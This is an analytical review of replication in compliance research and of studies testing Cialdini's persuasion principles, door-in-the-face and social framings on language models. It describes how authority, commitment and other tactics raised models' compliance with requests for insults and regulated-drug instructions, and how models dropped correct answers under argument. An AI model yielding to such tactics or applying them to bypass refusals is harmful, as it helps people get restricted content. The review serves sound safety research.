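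Replication Index also averaged only the positive half of the fitted curves and obtained 0.26 with one model and 0.44 with another. These figures mainly reflect how widely the effects vary, because the positive half of any curve centred on zero has a positive average.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, argue that an average of such different studies is meaningless, with or without correction. Among the food studies, the lowest effect (−0.24) came from listing vegetarian dishes in a separate part of a menu. The highest (3.08) came from serving customers 50% more pasta, which led them to eat more. A researcher on the pasta study told Simmons and his colleagues that it had not involved a nudge.

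The government trials avoid most of this dispute because they don't require guessing about missing results. They suggest that 0.43 is much too high an effect to expect in general, but that the average effect of an ordinary nudge is above zero.

### Where the spread comes from

Similarly, a 2021 review by O'Keefe and Hoeken found that choices about how to design a persuasive message, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains rather than losses, made little difference on average. The effects of these choices varied so widely that a persuader could not count on the usually better option to work better in the next case.

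Differences between people and places probably explain only a small part of such variation. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues examined 68 effects from 13 preregistered projects in which many laboratories followed the same procedure. They found little heterogeneity, and it tended to be greater for larger effects. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, found that effects varied considerably with the materials. The spread of effects may therefore depend more on how a study is operationalised than on its sample.

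### Compliance research beside the rest of psychology

Effects have also shrunk in replications outside compliance research. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications, and the replication effects were half as large as the originals.

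The newest figures come from SCORE, a US-funded programme. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, covers 58 psychology papers. Findings from 49.0% of them replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11. Across all disciplines, about 40% of papers showed no significant effect when replicated, and about 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

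The two projects sampled different journals and years, so the rise from 36% to 49% does not show that psychology has improved. The rate also depends on the definition of success. SCORE's researchers applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most lenient criterion combined the original result with the new one, so it carried over any bias in the original.

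Large original effects shrank the most. When the teams collected new data, the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11. When they used existing datasets, it fell only from 0.13 to 0.10. The original door-in-the-face and foot-in-the-door experiments reported correlations above 0.3, so this is a reason to expect smaller effects than they found. However, SCORE did not directly test these experiments, because they are decades older than the papers it sampled.

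The pooled correlations for the two techniques, between 0.07 and 0.17, are similar to SCORE's 0.11 for psychology. But SCORE's figure comes from new, preregistered studies, while the pooled correlations depend on what earlier researchers chose to report. If the pooled correlations were inflated as much as those that Kvarven and colleagues examined, the true averages would be only about 0.02 to 0.06. The successful replication in Cologne suggests that this correction is too large for door-in-the-face, at least when the requester follows the original procedure. No comparable successful replication supports the average for foot-in-the-door.

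## Cialdini's seven principles tested on language models

The first tests of these principles on a language model were informal. According to GeekWire, the Seattle entrepreneur Dan Shapiro tried ideas from social psychology in his own conversations with ChatGPT. He then joined Generative AI Labs, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The group recruited Cialdini and the psychologist Angela Duckworth, released a preprint about one small model in 2025, and published a larger study of three newer models in the journal PNAS in 2026. It also tested more requests and a larger model. Persuasion raised average compliance in all of the group's tests, by a reported 10 to 39 points or so.

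### One small model and two requests

In a 2025 experiment, Meincke and colleagues tested two requests on GPT-4o mini, one for an insult and one for instructions for making a common local anaesthetic, which they classed as a restricted drug. Across the 14 prompt pairs, one for each combination of principle and request, the model complied in 33.3% of control conversations and 72.0% of persuasion conversations.

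| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Drug, control | Drug, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |
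| All seven | 28.1% | 67.4% | 38.5% | 76.5% |

Thirteen of the 14 increases were statistically significant. The exception was liking with the drug request, where the control prompt already succeeded 99.9% of the time, leaving almost no room for an increase. Significance means little here because, with 1,000 conversations per prompt, a difference of 5 percentage points is always significant.

The same principle often had very different effects on the two requests. An expert's endorsement increased compliance by 90.5 points for the drug request and 40.5 points for the insult request. A time limit, which tested scarcity, increased it by 29.1 points for the drug request and 71.9 points for the insult request. Commitment produced the largest increase for both requests.

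Some of this unevenness may come from how Meincke and colleagues prepared the prompts. They calibrated the wording separately for each principle to keep compliance away from 0% and 100%. No technique can raise a rate that is already 100%, but each increase in compliance now depends partly on the calibration, and they give this as a reason not to rank the principles. Reciprocity and scarcity needed an opening exchange before the request, so for those two they generated the model's first reply once and reused it in every conversation. A different first reply might have led to a different compliance rate, however many times they ran the rest of the conversation.

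### More requests, then a larger model

The team next tried three more insults and two more drugs on GPT-4o mini, in 70,000 conversations. The model complied with 22.2% of the control prompts, and the persuasion prompts raised that rate by 28.4 points, about 10 points less than for the original two requests. If the researchers had calibrated their wording on the original requests, we would expect a smaller increase here, because that wording may suit other requests less well. In that case, the lower figure is a better estimate of how these prompts affect compliance with requests they weren't written for.

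The regression table for this test doesn't quite match the description. Its coefficients imply that about 80% of the conversations asked for insults, but the three insults and two drugs described would make that 60%. The mix hardly affects the lift, which was about 28 points for both kinds of request, but it does affect the overall control rate, since the control rate was about 13% for insults and 58% for drugs.

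Persuasion had a much weaker effect in a pilot on GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family. The pilot tested each of the seven principles on requests involving four insults and three drugs, for a total of 49 combinations. In 12 of them, GPT-4o complied with the control prompt every time. In another 10, it never complied with either the control or the persuasion prompt. Meincke and colleagues excluded these 22 combinations and reported that persuasion raised compliance in the other 27 by 10.4 percentage points, from 23% with the control prompt.

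The exclusions make persuasion look more effective. When the control prompt never succeeded, a combination stayed in the analysis if the persuasive prompt sometimes worked and was dropped if it always failed. Across all 49 combinations, the average lift was at most about 5.7 points, compared with about 31 points for GPT-4o mini when its two sets of requests are combined. Even in the 27 combinations that remained, the lift was 14.6 points for insults and only 1.7 for drugs.

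GPT-4o may have been harder to persuade than GPT-4o mini. But the team had adjusted the prompts for GPT-4o mini, and the many results at 0% or 100% suggest that these prompts suited GPT-4o poorly. The pilot doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Three reasoning models and six substances

The 2026 study used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the researchers turned this feature on. The researchers dropped the insults and asked only for help making regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven principles and two conditions, for a total of 126,000.

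Newer models often give part of an answer instead of refusing or complying outright, so Meincke and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no label with three levels: no compliance, partial compliance that left out key details, and full compliance. A model judge applied the scale, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. The raters checked 70 conversations, according to Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026).

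Compliance rose 16 points, from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table shows the results for each principle across all models and substances, alongside the average increase for the original two requests in 2025.

| Principle | Control, 2026 | Persuasion, 2026 | Lift, 2026 (points) | Lift, 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 65.5 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 90.2 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 10.5 |
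| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 8.6 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 50.5 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 11.0 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 34.5 |

Commitment again had the largest effect, and without it the average increase would be about 12 points. Control rates ranged from 19% to 57% although the models and substances were the same throughout, so wording mattered even without a persuasion technique.

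Each of the seven principles raised compliance in all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Chance does not plausibly explain such a consistent result. But the researchers wrote only one prompt pair for each principle, so the 21 results are closer to seven tests repeated on three models than to 21 separate tests.

The researchers also refined the prompts through some trial and error. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they do the opposite and "compliance rates plummet", so the researchers made the tactics subtler. For scarcity, for example, they placed the time limit among routine details so that it would not look artificial. Some cruder attempts apparently reduced compliance, so the 21 positive lifts show what persuasion can do after someone has adapted the wording to the models, rather than what a typical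 first attempt would do. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* describes the 2026 study as preregistered, but registering a final set of prompts would not reveal how many earlier versions had failed.

Some individual results were far from the average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when it came from a stranger and 66% of the time when it came from a family member. This 60-point increase is almost three times the average for unity. The article also states that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance, but the odds ratio for the whole study is 1.93, which is slightly less than double, and the compliance rate rose by less than half.

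### Choosing requests that models sometimes grant

To choose the six substances, the researchers started from the US federal drug schedules and an official list of chemicals used to make drugs, and grouped the substances by pharmacological category. They tested every candidate without persuasion, then drew from each category one substance that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with.

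This avoided the problem that had spoiled nearly half of the GPT-4o pilot. It also made the choice of substances less arbitrary than in 2025, when the researchers themselves selected the only drug in the main experiment. However, the 16-point lift applies only to requests on which the models were already inconsistent.

Suppose a technique doubles the odds of compliance with any request. A control rate of 35% would rise 17 percentage points to 52%, which is close to what the study found. A control rate of 1% would rise only to 2%, and one of 99% only to 99.5%. Choosing requests from the middle of the range therefore makes an effect easier to detect, but it also gives close to the largest lift that such a technique could produce.

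However, techniques don't necessarily multiply the odds of compliance by a constant. In 2025, commitment raised compliance with the drug request from 0.7% to 100%. The effect on requests that models almost always refuse is therefore unknown, and might be large for some techniques. The study also doesn't estimate how many objectionable requests fall into the middle range, which is needed to work out how much persuasion adds to the overall risk.

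Meincke and colleagues conclude that a malicious user needs only well-known persuasion tactics and no technical skill. But the control prompts succeeded 35.3% of the time, so such a user may not need persuasion either. If every control prompt had succeeded at exactly that rate, asking in two fresh conversations would have produced at least one compliant reply 58% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a single persuasive attempt. The real figure would be lower because the rates varied between prompts and substances. Persuasion would matter most for requests that a model refuses however often someone asks, and the selection procedure excluded those.

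### Why the lift fell from 39 points to 16

Meincke and colleagues say the smaller lift is unsurprising because the earlier study used a smaller model without reasoning and an easier request, the insult. Their own data do not support the claim that the insult was easier. In 2025, the lift was 38.0 points for the drug request, almost the same as the 39.3 points for the insult. Although an insult is less dangerous than drug instructions, GPT-4o mini refused it more often, granting it in 28.1% of control conversations compared with 38.5% for the drug request.

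The overall control rate was 35.3% in the 2026 study and 33.3% in the 2025 study, so the later study had about as much room for an increase. Its substances were plausibly more tightly regulated than a local anaesthetic, but the selection procedure largely cancelled any difference in difficulty.

The stronger-model explanation has better support. In the GPT-4o pilot, the researchers used the same setup and scoring with a different model, and the lift fell sharply. But GPT-4o did not use reasoning, so a large drop can occur without reasoning. The pilot's lift was also smaller than the 16 points in the reasoning models, perhaps because the researchers had by then written subtler prompts.

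The effect of reasoning remains untested because all 126,000 conversations had it switched on. Persuasion still worked, so Meincke and colleagues suggest that the susceptibility lies beneath a model's explicit reasoning. But only a comparison using the same models and prompts with reasoning off could show whether reasoning reduced the lift, increased it or made no difference.

Several other things changed between the two main experiments:

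| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One OpenAI model without reasoning | Three models from different companies, with reasoning |
| Requests | One insult and one drug | Six regulated substances |
| Authority prompt | An expert vouches for the request | A famous scientist makes the request |
| Scarcity prompt | The user states a time limit | Routine details imply a time limit |
| Scoring | Complied or did not | No, partial or full compliance |

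Dolan describes the 2026 rates as covering conversations in which the models complied "in some capacity", which suggests that partial answers counted. Counting them raises both the control rate and the persuasion rate, and could have increased or reduced the lift depending on whether the persuasion prompts or the control prompts produced more partial answers.

The fall was also uneven across the principles, with authority, commitment and scarcity accounting for more than nine-tenths of it. The researchers had substantially changed how they tested authority and scarcity. For authority, a famous scientist making a request may be a weaker cue than an expert vouching for it. The commitment technique still placed an easier request before the target one, but compliance in its control condition rose from about 10% to 47%. Even perfect compliance with the technique would therefore have given a lift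 of only 53 points, compared with 90 in 2025.

The lifts for liking and reciprocity were already small and barely changed. The lift for social proof rose from 11 to 19 points, which is hard to explain if the newer models were more resistant to persuasion in general. The rise may be partly because the 2025 control prompt for social proof already obtained the insult 90.4% of the time, which left little room for a lift.

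Stronger models probably explain some of the decline, but these experiments can't show how much. Running the 2026 prompts on GPT-4o mini, with the 2026 substances and scoring, would isolate the effect of the models. If the lift returned to almost 40 points, Meincke and colleagues would have good evidence for that part of their explanation.

### The "parahuman" interpretation

Meincke and colleagues call the models' susceptibility "parahuman", meaning that a model behaves as if it had human motives, such as a wish to fit in or to please an expert. They do not claim that it has feelings or experiences. They suspect that the behaviour comes from training on human writing.

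The results support a modest version of this idea. Wording based on all seven principles moved compliance in the direction that research on people would predict, in models from three companies. It is less clear whether the resemblance goes further. Neither study tested the same requests on people, so the comparison relies on human research in which most of the principles have few direct replications. The resemblance also did not seem to extend to effect size in 2025, when Meincke and colleagues noted that their effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments.

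It is also hard to say what result would count against the idea that models are parahuman. In the 2026 tests, the models sometimes commented on the tactics in their reasoning, as in "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and colleagues see a human parallel here too, because people become less susceptible to a tactic once they are aware of it. But if giving in to flattery and recognizing it both count as human-like, neither helps show whether a model is parahuman.

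Social proof may offer a sharper test, because imitating people and having humanlike motives could lead to different predictions. A model that wanted to fit in with its own kind should follow other models. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if people in a survey say it should, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This is consistent with a model having learned how people in texts respond to one another, and is not evidence that it treats other models as peers.

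However, their 2025 social proof prompts cited other language models. When the user said that 92% of those models, rather than 8%, had complied with similar requests, GPT-4o mini's compliance rose from 1.0% to 17.5% for the drug request and from 90.4% to 95.8% for the insult request. This result conflicts with Meincke and Shapiro's remark as worded, though they may have been thinking of newer models.

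In the preprint, Meincke and colleagues claimed only to have shown that persuasion techniques can influence a model's compliance. They noted that they had used only English prompts, that small changes in wording might weaken the effects, and that later models might be more resistant. In 2026, they described the susceptibility as a property of language models as a class. Three models from three companies are better evidence for this than one, but all three are among their makers' smaller and cheaper models, and the researchers had adapted the prompts to work on newer systems. They reported on one larger model, GPT-4o, and persuasion showed no benefit in nearly half of the combinations.

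## Whether results carry over to other techniques and models

If language models in general are susceptible to persuasion, techniques that Meincke and colleagues did not test should also work, including on models they did not use. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree on this. In one, door-in-the-face raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others. In the second, the same kinds of social framing worked best on nearly every model.

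### Door-in-the-face on nine models

In August 2026, Til Jordan tested nine commercial models for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Each of the 60 target requests was for one negative opinion about a type of organisation, such as which airline or advertising agency is worst in some respect. The user first made a large request, which was for the model to rank every organisation of that type, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. After the model replied, the user made the target request without linking it to the first. In the control condition, the user made only the target request.

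Jordan ran each request ten times per condition, so each compliance rate comes from 600 conversations. A reply counted as compliant only if two model judges from other companies both labelled it compliant. The last column of the table shows a further condition, in which the model first refused a large request on another topic.

| Model | Control | Door-in-the-face | Lift (points) | Lift after an unrelated refusal (points) |
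|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 | −6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 | −11.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 | −30.5 |
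| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | −25.8 |

The technique significantly raised compliance on four models and lowered it on three. Different control rates don't explain this, because Opus 5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had control rates between 25% and 30%. Nor do a few odd requests, because the change in compliance was higher on Opus 5 than on Gemini 3.1 Pro for 50 of the 60 requests and lower for only one.

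Jordan attributes the split to the company and model family. This explanation fits loosely at best, since Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 come from the same company and generation but moved in opposite directions. The choice of requests may also matter, because Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts, so they sit near the point where that model starts to refuse. Jordan suggests choosing requests the same way for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might show a gain on that model.

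There is also some doubt about whether the Opus 5 result is door-in-the-face. Both judges labelled its reply to the large request an outright refusal in only 57.5% of conversations. After those refusals, it granted the target request 42.3% of the time. In the other conversations it did so at least 97% of the time, but it had often already supplied part of the ranking, so those look more like foot-in-the-door. When Jordan counted only the conversations with a clear refusal and compared each request with its own control rate, the lift was still 33.7 points, or 27.0 with every conversation weighted equally. Most of the effect therefore seems to remain, although these conversations are no longer a random sample because the model's own behaviour determined which ones were counted.

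### What an unrelated refusal does

In a door-in-the-face conversation, unlike in the control, the model has just refused something and the new request is a scaled-down version of the refused one. The unrelated-refusal condition keeps only the first of these differences. In another condition, the user opened with a harmless question. This lowered compliance on every model, so the gains don't come simply from having an earlier exchange.

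Jordan compared the unrelated refusals with a new set of control and door-in-the-face conversations. On every model, the new door-in-the-face lift was within three points of the first one, which amounts to a small direct replication by the same researcher.

On Haiku 4.5, an unrelated refusal cut compliance by 30.5 points, almost to zero. A related refusal cut it by 12.3 points less, and that difference is the benefit of the retreat. On Opus 5, the unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points and the retreat added another 21.5. Compliance was higher after the related refusal than after the unrelated one on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was significant on seven. The effect of an earlier refusal varied enough between models to reverse the overall result.

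However, part of that benefit may come from staying on the same topic. The unrelated condition both changes the subject and removes the retreat. Jordan notes that separating the two would require another condition that opens with a harmless question about something else.

### Refusals from public benchmarks

The 60 requests for opinions are an unusual thing for a model to refuse. To test whether the effect extended to more typical refusals, Jordan gave six of the models 7,664 prompts from ten standard public benchmarks that measure when models refuse. Jordan left out the harmful prompts and looked for those that a model sometimes refused and sometimes granted, which produced 399 combinations of model and request. Each was tried once per condition.

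Door-in-the-face produced no significant gain on any of the six models. The largest estimate was +4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. The estimate for Opus 5 was −13.3 points (confidence interval −33 to 7). It is very imprecise because it comes from only 30 requests, but the interval excludes a gain close to 36.5 points. The estimate for Haiku 4.5, from 144 requests, was +1.4 points (−7 to 10), so its earlier 16-point drop did not reappear either.

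Jordan traces the difference to what the requests ask for. Most of the benchmark refusals concerned something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. When Jordan rewrote 265 of these requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models granted 263 of them every time. This is strong evidence about what makes models refuse but little evidence about door-in-the-face, because almost no refusals were left for the technique to overcome. The direct evidence about the technique is weaker. Across 39 cases where a model sometimes refused to give an explanation or opinion, the average lift was 6.4 points, with an interval from −4.6 to 17.7.

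### Consistency with an earlier refusal

Jordan's explanation is that a model's next reply tends to stay consistent with the refusal already in the conversation. Opus 5 mostly declined to give the opinions on the ground that it would be guessing. A model that has refused to present a guess as objective fact can still consistently offer one labelled as an opinion. But a model that has refused to write certain instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter version of them, so asking for less doesn't help.

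This explanation resembles Cialdini's principle of commitment more than it resembles reciprocity, the usual explanation for door-in-the-face in people. It fits the difference between opinions and usable content, but it doesn't explain why an unrelated refusal helped on Opus 5 and hurt on Haiku 4.5. For the Opus models, Jordan suggests that an extreme request makes a modest one look reasonable by contrast, a rival explanation that Cialdini's team tried to rule out in 1975.

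Further checks neither confirmed nor refuted the explanation. The target request succeeded much more often when the model had ended its refusal by offering something that already covered that request (odds ratio 5.3). But the association disappeared once Jordan accounted for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the large request. Jordan had also registered a prediction that Opus 5 would be persuaded out of refusals based on uncertainty but not those based on principle. None of the 60 requests drew a clear refusal on principle, so the prediction went untested. A better test of the explanation would insert the same scripted refusal into every conversation and include the offer in only some of them.

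None of the 5,400 door-in-the-face replies mentioned a persuasion tactic. Jordan takes this as evidence that the technique backfired for some reason other than models recognizing it. But models may recognize a tactic without mentioning it in their replies. When models commented on tactics in the tests by Meincke and colleagues, they did so in their reasoning.

### Thirteen kinds of framing on five models

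Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, avoided refusals by giving models two harmless but conflicting instructions, such as describing a museum's evening events only as educational and only as entertainment. When nothing favoured either instruction, the models tried to follow both in 87% of cases on average. The researchers then added a short social framing before the second instruction, such as an appeal to a past favour or a claim to be the model's supervisor, and counted how often the model followed only that instruction.

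The researchers wrote 400 framings averaging eight words, about 30 for each of 13 strategies, and tested them with 50 pairs of instructions in both orders. The five models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Each conversation was a single message, and the temperature was zero. On average, the framings raised the share of replies that followed only the second instruction from 3.8% to 46.9%, although nonsense text in the same position produced part of that rise.

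Models differed in how much they responded, but the order of the strategies was similar. Geng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 0 when several rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. They obtained 0.84. For m rankings, W converts to the average correlation between pairs of them:

(m·W − 1) / (m − 1) = (5 × 0.84 − 1) / 4 = 0.80

Reciprocity, claims of official status and commands to override other instructions ranked near the top, while social proof and hypothetical scenarios ranked near the bottom. Without Mistral-7B, the smallest model, W rises to 0.92. The five models include two Qwen models and two Mistral models, so the sample is less varied than it might seem.

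Each strategy had about 30 wordings, so this ranking depends less on any single phrase than a ranking based on one prompt pair per principle. Yet it is almost the reverse of the ranking in the 2026 Wharton study. The table compares the principles that have close counterparts in both studies.

| Principle | Lift on refused requests, Meincke and colleagues (points) | Followed only the framed instruction, Geng and colleagues (average of five models) |
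|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 36 | 39% |
| Social proof | 19 | 26% |
| Authority | 10 | 45% |
| Liking | 7 | 52% |
| Reciprocity | 7 | 63% |

The tests apply the persuasion principles in very different ways. For commitment, the Wharton conversations included an easier request that the model had already fulfilled, while the short framings only told the model that it had helped before. A ranking of the principles can therefore be stable across models but hold only for one way of wording them.

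### Why one result varies by model and the other does not

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Jordan measured whether one technique helps or hurts, whereas Geng and colleagues ranked 13 strategies by how often each succeeded. Their ranking could hardly detect harm, because even without framing the models followed only the second instruction, the one to be framed, in 2% to 10% of cases, so that rate had little room to fall. Harm would instead appear as a rise in replies that follow only the other instruction. On Mistral-7B, framing raised the share of those replies from 9% to 39%, compared with 27% that followed only the framed instruction. By that measure, the framings backfired on one of the five models, although nonsense text raised the share even more.

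The results are probably stable partly because the tasks are harmless. Companies train their models to refuse in different ways, and those differences matter less when there is nothing to refuse. An experiment in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* supports this. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models current in late 2026 to choose a word to complete a sentence, with or without a list of answers supposedly from other participants. The models included GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and came from the same three companies as Jordan's. When ten participants all chose a word that the model sometimes chose on its own, but less often than its usual answer, every model shifted towards that word, by 33 to 73 points.

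However, refusals alone don't reverse a technique's effect. All 21 of the Wharton lifts in 2026 were positive on requests that the models often refused, although the researchers had adjusted those prompts to the models.

Another difference is that the framing study used single messages. In a door-in-the-face conversation, the model's first reply becomes part of the prompt for its second, so each model receives a slightly different treatment. For example, 90% of Opus 5's refusals of the large request ended with an offer to do something else, compared with 66% of Haiku 4.5's. A scripted refusal would remove this difference, but perhaps not all of the variation in results between models. The Wharton commitment condition used a scripted first reply, and according to Jordan its effect was still 16 points on Haiku 4.5, 33 on GPT-5 mini and 60 on Gemini 3 Flash. Commitment had the largest average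 effect of the seven principles but ranked fifth on Haiku 4.5.

Results also depend on the model, even with harmless tasks and single messages. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas along with a position the model did not favour. They either described the position as the model's own previous answer or instructed the model to consider it. GPT-4o switched to the position 90% of the time when it was described as a previous answer and 76% of the time when instructed to consider it. GPT-5.4 switched 12% and 85% of the time, respectively. The instruction had the stronger effect on five of the eight models, and the previous-answer framing did on the other three.

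Wang and Koch describe the reversal as a difference between older and newer models. Age doesn't explain it well, because they count Phi-4 as newer and DeepSeek-V3.2 as older, although Phi-4 came out about a year earlier. But the reversal shows that a ranking found on one group of models can fail on another. The five open-weight models may agree partly because they are alike.

The door-in-the-face reversals most plausibly occur because models differ in how they respond to a refusal already in the conversation, a difference the unrelated-refusal condition detected directly. Comparison with the framing study can't settle this, because the two studies tested no models in common. Running the 400 framings on Jordan's nine models would show how much of the stability comes from the choice of models.

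### Updated models and what a snapshot preserves

Repeating an experiment on an updated model is not a direct replication, because the model has changed. If a prompt that worked in spring fails on the autumn version, the original result may have been a fluke, or the update may have changed how the model responds. Researchers can't tell which unless they also repeat the prompt on the old version. This is a practical problem, since Geng and colleagues mention an earlier report that persuasion prompts had stopped working on updated models.

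Only one of the nine models in the door-in-the-face study, GPT-5 mini, was a fixed snapshot. The other eight names refer to whichever version the company is currently serving, so anyone who reruns the experiment will test the versions being served at that time, as Jordan points out.

A snapshot preserves the numbers a model learned in training, and so the probability of each next token after a given text, but not the settings and filters used with the model. Jordan left the temperature and similar settings at the companies' defaults, which the companies can change. Some companies also run separate filters that block a prompt before the model can answer. On Opus 5, a filter stopped 794 of the 7,664 benchmark prompts, about as many as the model itself refused (790). A new filter could change the measured refusal rate even if the model stayed the same. Open-weight models avoid most of these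 problems because researchers can keep their own copy and run it with their own settings.

Requests can also go out of date. Jordan put the six Wharton drug requests to two OpenAI models without any persuasion. GPT-5 mini refused five of the six in at least three of four attempts, but the newer GPT-5.6 sol refused only one that often, so a technique has less room to raise compliance on the newer model. A team could choose requests that the newer model refuses more often, but the study would then be a conceptual replication.

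### The missing independent repeat

No independent team appears to have repeated the Wharton experiments. The 2026 study came from largely the same researchers as the 2025 one and was not a direct replication of it. Jordan's work is the closest to an outside check because it used the same GPT-5 mini snapshot, but it tested a different technique on different requests. That technique produced a lift of 5.2 points, which was not significant, compared with 33 points for commitment in the Wharton study. The snapshot was still running in August 2026, so a direct replication on one of the three Wharton models was possible at least until then.

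No one seems to have published a test of whether the seven principles get models current in late 2026 to grant requests they normally refuse. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used such models, but a shift in word choice is weak evidence about whether a model would grant such a request.

Experience with other prompting techniques suggests that a repeat would be worthwhile. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) reports that techniques that supposedly improve a model's reasoning often failed to produce consistent gains in conceptual replications. Those techniques aim at better answers rather than compliance, and the models tested are now old, but the techniques had also looked effective in the studies that introduced them.

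## Tests on stated beliefs and on rule-bound decisions

Researchers have also measured whether pressure changes a model's answer to a factual question, its rating of a politician or its decision under written rules. The effects vary widely, from almost no change to a case where a small model abandoned nearly all its correct answers. Some of this variation comes from differences in the controls the experiments used.

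### Correct answers given up under argument

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. They then sent each model up to four messages, written by GPT-4o, that argued for the wrong answer. Some messages repeated the false claim, while others used logic, credentials or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the question again and recorded whether yes or no had the higher probability. They kept these checks out of the conversation so that one answer could not influence the next.

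The table shows how often each model avoided moving from the right answer to the wrong one across all four messages.

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
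| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the smaller Qwen model resisted persuasion better than the one ten times as large. Llama 3.2-3B changed its answer on about 96% of the questions, and 82.5% of those changes came at the first persuasive message. The 82.5% is the study's best-known figure, but it measures how quickly the model changed its answers rather than how often.

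Additional tactics made some models easier to persuade and others harder. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that gave GPT-4o mini low self-esteem reduced its resistance by 19.2 points on average. Presenting the source as a supervisor raised Mistral 7B's resistance score on general facts from 8.9% to 27.4%. The method of measurement also affected resistance, which fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and topic when the researchers asked models to state their confidence with each answer.

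### How often answers change anyway

Huang and colleagues' baseline condition already included persuasion, because it used the four kinds of message without the additional tactics. Comparing other conditions with this baseline shows what the tactics added, but measuring the effect of persuasion as a whole requires a control with no persuasion, since models often change their answers when simply asked again. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* describes a 2025 test in which an AI program judged each statement ten times and gave the same answer every time for only 73% of the statements.

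Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of changing its answer whenever someone repeats the question. A test that asks up to four more times and stops at the first change would record a change on

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

of the questions, with no persuasion at all. If the test follows only answers that began correct, every change on a yes-or-no question is also a change to the wrong answer, so it looks like successful persuasion.

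Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing the probabilities of yes and no instead of drawing an answer at random, so the same conversation should produce the same answer. But any added message changes the conversation, so a suitable control would put neutral text of similar length before the repeated question.

For Llama 3.2-3B, the timing of the changes suggests that the arguments had an effect. If the messages had only made the model answer at random, about 94% of its answers would have changed by the fourth check, which is close to the observed figure. But only 53% of those changes would have come at the first check, whereas Huang and colleagues observed 82.5%.

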